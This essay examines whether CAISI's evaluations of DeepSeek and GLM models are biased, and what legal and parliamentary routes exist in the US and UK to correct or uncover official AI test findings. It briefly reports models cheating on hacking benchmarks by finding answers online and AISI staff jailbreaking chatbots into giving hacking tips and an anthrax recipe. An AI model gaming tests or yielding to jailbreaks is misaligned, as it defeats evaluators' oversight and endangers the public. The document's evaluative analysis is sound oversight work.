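These shares are only a guide to CAISI's final scores. Its trend figure used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and CAISI has not published each benchmark's weight in that larger calculation. A later CAISI report named several older tests that also count towards the scores, including two more on cyber. If CAISI also used them in May, they would reduce CTF-Archive-Diamond's share, though perhaps only for models tested on them.

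DeepSeek's hacking score has a further weakness, because CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 puzzles and used the formula to estimate the rest. This is a legitimate way to save time if the sample is typical, but CAISI did not say how many puzzles it ran or how it chose them. A fifth of the weight in the table depends on this estimated score, which CAISI was still using in July.

### What the critics said, and CAISI's answers

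In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the gap to the same three benchmarks and noted that CAISI had estimated part of the hacking score. CAISI doesn't seem to have replied to its critics by name, but it had already addressed several of their objections in its reports.

Outsiders can't rerun all the tests. They can't rerun PortBench at all, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2 is only partly closed to them, because its questions belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, an outside body that runs its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public. CAISI holds questions back because models may have seen published questions, and even the answers, during training. A company can't have trained on PortBench if nobody outside CAISI has it. Secrecy therefore makes PortBench a more trustworthy measure of ability,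 but it also makes the test harder to check. CAISI had promised to publish a fuller description.

CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the benchmark's owners, by averaging over tasks. This doesn't obviously help American models. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gave official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI's scores for both were about six points lower.

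CAISI said that it had committed to its overall benchmark suite in advance and had not picked tests by their results, but it published no dated plan that would let outsiders confirm this. Even an evaluator that commits early can guess from earlier models' results which tests will suit which country's models. One of CAISI's charts did select benchmarks by result. It set the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, where V4 looked competitive, beside those from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The same document included the complete table, but the chart alone exaggerates the contrast.

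To rule out a faulty installation, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This is good evidence that the model worked properly on short questions, but weaker evidence that it did so on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where it must use tools over many steps and a mismatch with the testing software could hurt its performance more.

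Brand and Lambert's broader objection was that CAISI gave every model the same simple program for using tools. CAISI also gave every model the same fixed budget, 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles. Companies train their models to work with more elaborate tools, so Brand and Lambert wanted testers to use the set-up each model works best with, and prompts written for it. Uniform treatment may suit one model better than another, though it is easy to defend against a charge of favouritism. We don't know which country's models it suited here. Brand thinks open models are closer to the leaders than Lambert does.

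If CAISI did fail to bring out the full capabilities of DeepSeek's models, it also understated how dangerous they are. A low hacking score makes the company's engineers look less capable, but it also reassures people who might be targets. Anyone concerned mainly with security should therefore want CAISI to try as hard as it can to make Chinese models perform well.

In its July evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

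CAISI's cost comparison included only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI removed those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Removing expensive models excluded the comparisons in which DeepSeek would probably have looked cheapest. But buyers want to compare models of similar ability, and GPT-5.4 mini's overall score was close to DeepSeek's. Even against this rival, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could use, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI listed that result among its key findings, although Lutnick's department had announced seven months earlier that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. Its willingness to publicise the reversal suggests that CAISI was not determined to make DeepSeek look bad.

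CAISI has also disclosed a flaw in its own tests that favoured American models. In late 2025 it searched its records for models that had cheated, for example by looking up the answers online. Many models had tried, but every successful case it described involved an American model. On a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 had found answers on the web three times. Removing those could lower its score by at most 7.5 points, which is far too little to explain its lead of more than 33 points over DeepSeek V3.1.

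### How CAISI's estimate compares with others

If CAISI had biased its measurements, its estimate of the gap should stand out from independent estimates. It is on the high side, but it doesn't stand out much.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Its more recent comparison put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. According to Brand and Lambert, Epoch's index also uses item response theory, so the choice of tests probably accounts for more of the difference than the formula does.

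*How far behind are open models?* offers the most useful comparison. It analyses 17 benchmarks and was written by the people who run one of them, WeirdML. Open models were four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models made little difference to recent results. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, based on a mixture of public and private tests, falls between DeepSeek's account and the worst of the private results. Other people's data also show the pattern in CAISI's table, where DeepSeek keeps up on familiar tests and falls behind on hidden ones. This may be because developers train on published questions or very similar ones.

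That analysis also contains a caution about ARC-AGI-2. Its "semi-private" questions have passed through American developers' commercial services during earlier testing, so those companies have had some chance to see them. Developers of open models have had less chance, because their models usually run on other firms' computers. Nobody has shown that a leak occurred, but one would tend to help the closed models and exaggerate the gap. The test has a fifth of the weight in CAISI's table.

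The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also questioned the trend, noting that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it fairly steady. It added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". However, the 17-benchmark analysis also found the gap widening from January 2025, on both public and private tests. Independent measurements of the trend differ, so CAISI's chart isn't good evidence of an agenda.

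Two months later, CAISI's estimates moved in China's favour. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about four months behind in hacking, level with Opus 4.6 from February. The July results included no test of abstract reasoning, and CAISI did not explain why. Leaving that domain out of the May table would have cut DeepSeek's deficit to Opus 4.6 from 7.7 points to 5.3. Part of the apparent catching-up may therefore come from the change of tests. That makes the trend harder to follow, but a centre trying to make China look weak would not have made this change.

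On this evidence, CAISI's measurements look competently done and not clearly biased, though they are somewhat sensitive to a few debatable choices. The eight-month figure is more uncertain than readers would guess from the headline.

### Choice of targets and publicity

There is a much stronger case that CAISI is partial in choosing which models to examine in public. The bias is in its instructions, so the case doesn't depend on anyone's private motives. The AI Action Plan told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and nothing comparable seems to oblige it to publish on American ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current description of its job, calls the other side's products "adversary" systems and tells staff to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

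Securing American dominance is an odd duty for a tester. CAISI hopes other countries will adopt the standards it writes, so it needs them to trust its measurements. Its duty to secure dominance also gives it a reason to prefer measurements that make American products look like the natural choice. The same people can do both jobs honestly, but a foreign government reading a CAISI report cannot know which job influenced a particular sentence.

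Testing Chinese models publicly has a security justification. Anyone can download their weights, CAISI needs no company's permission, and publishing the results doesn't disclose confidential information, as it might for an unreleased American model. These reasons explain some of the difference in treatment, but not the apparent lack of a full CAISI report on any American model already on sale. That gap became harder to excuse after June 2026, when officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports but it still published assessments of Chinese models afterwards.

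CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes results from American models for comparison. On a test of writing working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available goals, against 21% for GLM-5.2, a figure CAISI reports in an appendix. CAISI also tested the safeguards of several other American models, but not those of Mythos Preview, which had the highest score on the attack test. Readers who wanted to know the risks of American AI would have to piece them together from a report about a Chinese company.

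In his September 2025 statement, Secretary Lutnick clearly claimed more than the testers had. He described DeepSeek as both weak and dangerous, which would help promote American AI and support a ban on DeepSeek. Later releases were plainer, and the DeepSeek V4 page has no statement from the Secretary. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. These findings differed considerably from the first report's account of Chinese models, and NIST's page included no promotional statement about them.

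### What would settle the question

CAISI could publish the result of each attempt by each model, the weight of each benchmark, and the list of hacking puzzles that DeepSeek V4 tried. Outsiders could then recalculate the gap under other weightings in an afternoon. CAISI could also release results from PortBench without releasing the questions, and let an independent team run the test under supervision, using each developer's preferred tools. If DeepSeek still trailed, it would be very hard to argue that the measurement was unfair. To address suspicions about its choice of benchmarks, CAISI could give a dated copy of the test plan to someone outside the government before testing began.

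To show that it chooses which models to evaluate fairly, CAISI would have to list every model it had tested, say which results it had published and explain any omissions. It would be better to run the same tests for hijacking, jailbreaks and political slant on all the leading models and publish the results together. Publishing poor results for American models would be the best evidence of impartiality CAISI could offer.

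To judge the publicity, an investigator would need the drafts of the press release and the messages between the testers and the Secretary's office. These would show whether the testers objected to the word "dominates", and whether anyone asked them to soften the full report to match.

DeepSeek is unusual among developers because so much of the evidence about its models is public. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the public tests, so errors in those results should come to light fairly quickly. Only CAISI and its superiors have access to PortBench and the records behind the scores. NIST updated the DeepSeek V4 page a day after release and the September 2025 page that November, both times without noting what had changed. Anyone harmed by such a report can formally request a correction, but NIST is part of Lutnick's own department.

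## Correcting an official finding under US law

The procedure for requesting a correction from NIST comes from the Information Quality Act, a provision Congress put into a spending law in December 2000. The act required the White House budget office to write standards for the quality of government information, and required agencies to let affected people seek corrections. Each agency then wrote its own version of the rules.

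### What the Act covers

NIST's rules cover information that it "disseminates", either by distributing it to the public or by controlling someone else's release of it. A CAISI report on NIST's website seems clearly covered. But NIST excludes technical publications, research data, findings and reports that its employees publish, and it could argue that a CAISI evaluation is research of this kind. That reading would be strained for an evaluation that NIST issued in its own name, though the wording permits it.

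NIST also excludes press releases that announce information it has published elsewhere. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" is therefore probably exempt from correction, although far more people will have read it than the full DeepSeek report. In *Harkonen v. Department of Justice* (2015), an appeals court upheld a similar exclusion after a drug company executive asked the department to correct press releases about his conviction.

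The other exclusions cover most of CAISI's work. They apply to results that officials share only within government, reports for a single customer, and information that NIST gives Congress without publishing it.

Agencies must meet a stricter standard for "influential" scientific information, meaning information with a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. They must obtain peer review for it and disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results, which would greatly help anyone checking a CAISI score. But NIST does not expect to publish any influential information, because it isn't a regulator. That position is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek report, which a congressman cited in support of a ban. A requester could argue that such reports meet the definition, but NIST would decide whether they do.

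### How a request proceeds

1. An "affected person" writes to NIST's Management and Organization Office. This can be anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information, including a company, an association or a state government.
2. The requester identifies the information, explains how it affects them, and states which quality standard it breaches and why it is wrong. The burden of proof is on the requester. If the information went through formal, independent peer review, NIST presumes that it is objective.
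3. NIST forwards the request to the chief of the division that published the information. The chief first considers whether the request would show a breach if everything in it were true. If it would, the chief investigates and decides. The requester gets no hearing.
4. NIST tries to answer within 60 days. It can't take more than 120 without the requester's agreement, a limit that NIST (2019) adopted from a budget office memorandum. The reply must answer the requester's arguments point by point.
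5. The requester has 30 days to appeal to NIST's Associate Director for Laboratory Programs, who usually decides within another 60. Nobody who took part in the first decision may take part in the second, which is final for the whole Commerce Department.

A request that used all of this time would take 210 days, or about seven months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about a month after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so a correction could easily arrive after readers had moved on to another model. Appeals can take much longer in practice. In one case that later reached court, NIST refused a request in August 2020 and rejected the appeal in June 2021.

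The division chief can see the raw results. NIST requires its laboratory staff to keep notebooks that record their work in order, so that others can retrieve the results. The requester has no right to see the results or the notebooks. The chief is also judging the division's own work. The 2019 memorandum asks agencies to show the budget office their draft replies, which lets White House staff comment on the answer before the requester gets it.

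Even a successful challenge may not change the report, because NIST can respond to an error with a letter or a telephone call instead of withdrawing or correcting the text.

### A request against an incomplete report

Suppose CAISI reported that an American model failed in all ten attempts to break into a simulated hospital network, and called its hacking ability moderate. The testers also made ten attempts with a larger token budget, three of which succeeded, but left them out of the report. A group of hospitals relied on the report in deciding to postpone an expensive security upgrade.

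The hospitals use the report, so they count as affected. NIST's definition of objectivity requires the agency to present information in an "accurate, clear, complete, and unbiased manner", so the hospitals can argue that the omission breaches this standard even though every sentence in the report is true. If they could attach the results of the second ten attempts, they would have a strong case.

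The hospitals don't know about those attempts. If the model is on sale, they could pay for their own test, but CAISI often works with versions with reduced safeguards, which customers can't get. A suspicion that the testers didn't try hard enough won't meet the burden of proof. Even if the hospitals got the missing results, they might be told that the first ten attempts followed the standard protocol and the rest were exploratory. A fair-minded chief would probably add the second result to the report, which is all the hospitals need.

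Now suppose that CAISI finishes the same report and officials tell it not to publish. NIST won't consider a request to correct information it has not disseminated. Sending the report to the NSA or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act doesn't count as dissemination, so hospitals that obtained a copy through such a release would have nothing they could ask NIST to correct. NIST would add the rejected request to the figures the department reports to the budget office. An official who wants to hide a bad result therefore runs less risk under the Information Quality Act by publishing nothing than by publishing a misleading summary.

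### The Gold Standard Science order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which created a second way to correct scientific information. Each agency head must set up an internal process for handling alleged breaches of the order and of the agency's own scientific standards. The process is run by a "senior appointee", in practice someone the administration chose. The appointee can use the Information Quality Act's procedures to have information corrected, and can refer staff for discipline.

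Critics of CAISI would welcome most of these standards. The order calls for reproducible and transparent work, open acknowledgement of uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. An appointee who took the standards seriously could make CAISI disclose its benchmark weights or the number of hacking puzzles it actually ran.

Many scientists objected when the order came out that it puts a political appointee in charge of deciding whether a scientist has broken the rules. The appointee could use the process against testers who wrote an alarming report as easily as against testers who left something out. The risk is greater at CAISI because Michael Kratsios, whose office wrote the guidance on carrying out the order, is one of two White House officials Lutnick reportedly invited to co-manage the centre. NIST's correction procedure, updated in July 2026, still gives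 the first decision to the division chief and has no role for a senior appointee. The two processes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same report.

### Why courts seldom help

Someone who loses the appeal usually can't challenge the report in court. Federal law lets people challenge agency decisions as arbitrary, but a judge will normally hear the case only if the agency has taken a "final action", one that completes its decision-making and has legal consequences. Most official reports don't meet that definition. The challenger also needs standing, the right to bring a case, which usually requires a concrete injury that most people who dislike a report can't show.

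*Flue-Cured Tobacco v. EPA* (2002) shows that courts may be unable to review an official finding that has no legal force. In 1993 a report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. The tobacco industry sued, and a trial judge found that the agency had committed itself to the conclusion before the research began. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the judge was right about this. It held that the report was not a final agency action, and so not reviewable, because it required nothing of anyone, even if it might lead employers and states to restrict smoking. The same reasoning would apply to most CAISI reports, since nobody has a legal duty to act on them.

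In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a salt industry group and the US Chamber of Commerce used the Information Quality Act to dispute official claims about salt and blood pressure and to request detailed data from the trial behind them. The government refused, and they sued. The court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness, so it did not help them get the trial data, which was the equivalent of CAISI's raw results.

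NIST won a similar case in the D.C. Circuit, *Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth v. Raimondo* (2023). A group that believes explosives brought down a third World Trade Center building had asked NIST to correct its finding that fire caused the collapse. There is no good evidence for the group's theory, but the judges didn't need to consider it. They held that the Act creates no rights for third parties, and that the several hundred thousand dollars the group had spent on a rival study did not count as an injury. A group with strong evidence of an error in a NIST report would have lost for the same reasons.

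The ruling suggests how Congress could change this. A separate law requires NIST to publish a report on the likely cause of certain building collapses, and to provide the underlying data on request, with some exceptions. If NIST had published nothing about the building, someone could have sued over the missing report. If Congress placed a similar duty on CAISI, someone could sue over a suppressed evaluation. People still couldn't sue merely because they thought an evaluation was wrong.

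Two rulings from 2026 make it even harder to challenge a decision to stop publishing. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), four advocacy groups sued after agencies took down online environmental maps without notice. The judge dismissed the case in March because no law entitled the groups to the maps and the extra work of doing without them was not enough for standing. In August the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by several states to directives on postal ballots. According to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026), the majority reasoned that the disputed sections required nothing of "anyone outside the executive branch". The same would be true of an instruction to CAISI to pause its reports.

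Suing for damages is no easier. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless government appraisal. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress has not allowed people to sue the federal government for misrepresentation. The same rule would bar hospitals from suing the government over a careless AI evaluation they had relied on.

The rule keeping courts out of these disputes protects overly reassuring reports as well as accurate warnings, but there is a decent argument for it. The EPA was right about second-hand smoke, and the tobacco industry still kept the agency's report in litigation for most of a decade. If any company could sue over an unwelcome finding, the largest developers could afford to do it every time, and testers would learn to avoid alarming conclusions.

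### Anthropic's challenge to its designation

A company is in a much better position to bring a challenge when the government acts against it. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, during the dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The orders were legally binding and the company lost customers because of them, so it had both a decision to challenge and an injury.

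Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued twice, and so far it has won one case and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and acted arbitrarily, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers arguments and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. The government had to produce the record behind its decision, which Lin called "slim", along with emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior Pentagon official. Lin also pointed out that the government was discussing sensitive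 uses of Anthropic's Mythos model, which it would be unlikely to do if it feared sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a conflict.

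On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate" in the law, which defines a supply chain risk partly as a danger that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, explained that the majority thought motive irrelevant. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that the majority's reading would cover a supplier that openly enforced its contract.

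Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

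Neither case was about a safety test, but the litigation suggests that if an agency banned a model because of one, the developer could challenge the ban, demand the record behind it and dispute the test as part of that record. The developer might still lose, since judges may defer to officials who cite national security. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary review, so the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would have been harder to challenge than the procurement bans.

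If the government is too lenient with a developer, the developer has no reason to sue. A competitor might have standing if the lenient finding determined who got a contract. Members of the public would have to show that a particular report had injured them, and would then face the same obstacles as the tobacco companies.

### Ways to reach unpublished results

Several other routes might bring a withheld or misleading evaluation to light. None includes a power to order NIST to change a report.

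| Route | Access to raw results | Power to compel a correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom-of-information request | Only records that no exemption covers, though a judge can read the others in private | None; a court can order release |
| Commerce inspector general | Yes, for Commerce records | None; can recommend one |
| Government Accountability Office | Yes, with exceptions for some intelligence and internal advice | None; can recommend one |
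| Congressional committee | Yes, if it issues a subpoena and can enforce it | None by subpoena; Congress could pass a law |
| Staff who disclose | They may already have the results | None |

#### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the White House's unpublished testing framework. On 1 September it sued four parts of the executive branch, including the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

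The government quickly released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who had seen them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement. On 30 October the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found.

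Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter that told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

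The government relied on four exemptions. Exemption 1 protects national security secrets. Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects legal advice, internal deliberations and communications with the president.

Exemption 5 fits a draft order well, but it fits the finished framework less well because courts don't generally let agencies keep the rules they actually follow secret as "deliberations". The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover final documents, but the participating companies have presumably read the framework, which may weaken that claim. The government's national security claim could still defeat the request, as judges are reluctant to second-guess such claims.

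The 28 messages could be the best evidence of favouritism in the set, because they might show that officials approved one company's partners in days and kept another's waiting for weeks. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, but that wouldn't obviously justify hiding the approval dates.

Even if Protect Democracy won its whole case, it would not get test results, because it didn't ask for any. Anyone who wanted CAISI's unpublished evaluations would have to request them from NIST, which would probably cite Exemption 4 for a developer's secrets, Exemption 5 for drafts and Exemption 1 for anything classified. A judge could read the evaluations in private to decide whether the exemptions applied, but not to check the findings. The request could also take a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* noted that the government's backlog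 of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Protect Democracy got its refusal in 12 weeks, probably because it had sued.

#### The Commerce inspector general

The Commerce Department's inspector general can demand the department's records, interview its staff and subpoena documents from companies. The Commerce Secretary can't lawfully block an investigation. If the inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the Secretary, the Secretary must send the report to Congress within seven days.

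The Commerce Department's inspector general has already investigated political pressure on a scientific statement. In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters said it did not. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which like NIST is part of Commerce, then issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. The inspector general obtained internal messages, concluded in 2020 that senior Commerce officials had led a flawed process, and complained that the department was obstructing publication of the report. A separate inquiry found that Neil Jacobs, the agency's acting head at the time, had broken its scientific integrity policy, and he became its permanent head in 2025.

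An inspector general could find out in much the same way whether someone had softened a CAISI report. The investigation might stall if the evidence pointed to the National Cyber Director, because the White House has no inspector general. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

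#### Congress and its auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It accepts requests from the senior member of each party on a committee, so Representative Ro Khanna could ask for a review of CAISI without Republican support. If an agency refuses to hand over records, the GAO's head can sue. The president or the budget director can block a suit over certain internal records by certifying that their release would seriously impair the government's work. In 2002 a judge dismissed the GAO's suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. In 2017 Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue.

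The GAO would be well suited to checking whether CAISI gives every developer the same token budgets and tuning. However, its reviews usually take months, and its recommendations aren't binding.

A committee subpoena carries more force, but normally needs the support of the majority. If officials ignore it, the committee can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department then decides whether to charge officials of its own administration. The committee can also sue to enforce the subpoena, which is slow. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in 2019 and did not question him until 2021. An old law also requires agencies to give information to any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, which would let a minority act alone. An appeals court allowed members to sue under that law in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2023 after the members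 dropped their case.

Congress can at least make findings public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they read into the record, and a hearing can embarrass an agency into correcting a report. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued that Congress, which it described as "missing in action", should investigate AI risks itself.

#### Protection for staff who disclose

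All these investigators depend on someone knowing what to ask for. In the hospital example, only CAISI's testers and perhaps the developer know about the second ten attempts.

The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies to punish employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress added protection for staff who reveal censorship of research or technical information. It defined censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" such information, which closely describes burying an evaluation. But the employee must also reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or will cause one of the other harms listed above. A tester who only thinks a summary is too mild might not qualify for protection.

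An employee's legal protection depends on whom they tell. The law doesn't protect someone who gives a newspaper information that is classified or that another statute specifically forbids them to disclose. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' confidential information without authority, and it could cover much of what CAISI learns from developers. A tester is safer going to the inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that receives federal whistleblowers' complaints. NSA staff come under separate and generally weaker rules, so moving evaluations there also makes it harder for testers to speak up.

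If the Special Counsel finds a disclosure credible, the agency's head (the Commerce Secretary, for a disclosure about CAISI) must investigate and report back, usually within 60 days. The Special Counsel then sends the report to the president and Congress, with comments on whether it seems reasonable. An employee who suffers retaliation can win reinstatement and back pay from a separate board, but the board has no power over the finding that the employee complained about.

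## Parliament and the UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no general equivalent of the Information Quality Act, so nobody has a formal right to ask AISI to correct a finding. Most complaints would go to ministers or Parliament, because AISI is legally part of a government department.

### A directorate without a statute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the science department, which means that ministers can change its job without asking Parliament. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee in a February letter that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had also set up a team on criminal misuse and "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed. That instruction favours even treatment, unlike the American plan, which directed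 CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But a later minister could reverse Kyle's instruction, also without asking Parliament.

The testers' position has a slightly firmer basis in law than the institute's. The Civil Service Code, which rests on a 2010 act, forbids officials to "ignore inconvenient facts" in their advice or to knowingly mislead Parliament. A tester whose manager wants a result suppressed can complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, but the Code doesn't require anyone to publish the result. Under long-standing government guidance, AISI's directors appear before select committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction.

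MPs have worried about AISI's lack of power over developers since the institute's first year. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the science committee found that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, and it asked the next government to name any that had refused. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind. The AI minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

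An answer to that question would have been useful evidence of whether AISI was treating developers alike, or whether they were all cooperating with it equally. Instead, one refusal became public when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, then raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

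ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote that the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the minister was still defending voluntary testing but had not ruled out a law. A legal power to demand models would make AISI less dependent on developers, but it would not stop a minister from withholding the results. To prevent that, Parliament would have to give AISI a duty, or at least a right, to publish them.

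### Can AISI publish an unwelcome finding?

AISI regularly publishes findings that developers might dislike. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude and Gemini. They told the paper that they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it. AISI needs OpenAI's goodwill, so it would probably not have told a reporter this if it were frightened of the company or captured by it.

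AISI's report on Anthropic's Mythos is weaker evidence of the institute's independence from developers than it first seems. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the institute published the report six days after Anthropic announced the model, and found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than anything it had tested before. The government wrote to business leaders about the threat. But Anthropic had already said that it was holding the model back because of its hacking ability. The finding, though alarming for the public, therefore also suited the company, because it confirmed that the model was powerful and that Anthropic had been right to be careful.

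The system cards (safety documents) that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models also credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities, as Transformer noted. A minister can't easily suppress a finding that a US company decides to publish. But the company chooses which findings to include, and by then it has usually had a chance to fix the flaw. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, which is more than any one card would show. If the government broke that total down by company, readers could see how many each developer had left out.

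AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Times. The institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. A Times reporter watched four AISI experts use thousands of automated prompts to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name for safety reasons.

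The same article names OpenAI as the maker of a model that gave hacking tips, but does not name the maker of a model that gave instructions for a biological weapon. The difference is easy to defend, because naming the second model would tell people which one to try. But the omission also spares one company some embarrassment, and readers have to trust that AISI would protect any other developer in the same way.

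None of this shows what would happen if a finding embarrassed ministers. Suppose AISI discovered a serious flaw in a model that the government had just bought for the benefits system. Its directors could report the flaw privately, and the department could fix it without anyone outside knowing. There is no public sign that a minister has ever blocked an AISI finding, but an institute inside a department can avoid a confrontation by never proposing to publish.

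### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read two passages from the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

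Some of this is evidence of AISI's independence. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in their own names, although it contained a warning that a government keen on AI investment might not have wanted. They addressed it to the Prime Minister rather than the minister they answer to, and they were candid about their uncertainty.

But it was Burnham who decided to publish the letter. He told the committee that he would make it public that afternoon, while *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that he had asked AISI to publish it. Downing Street issued the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) on GOV.UK, and AISI posted it on its own site the same day.

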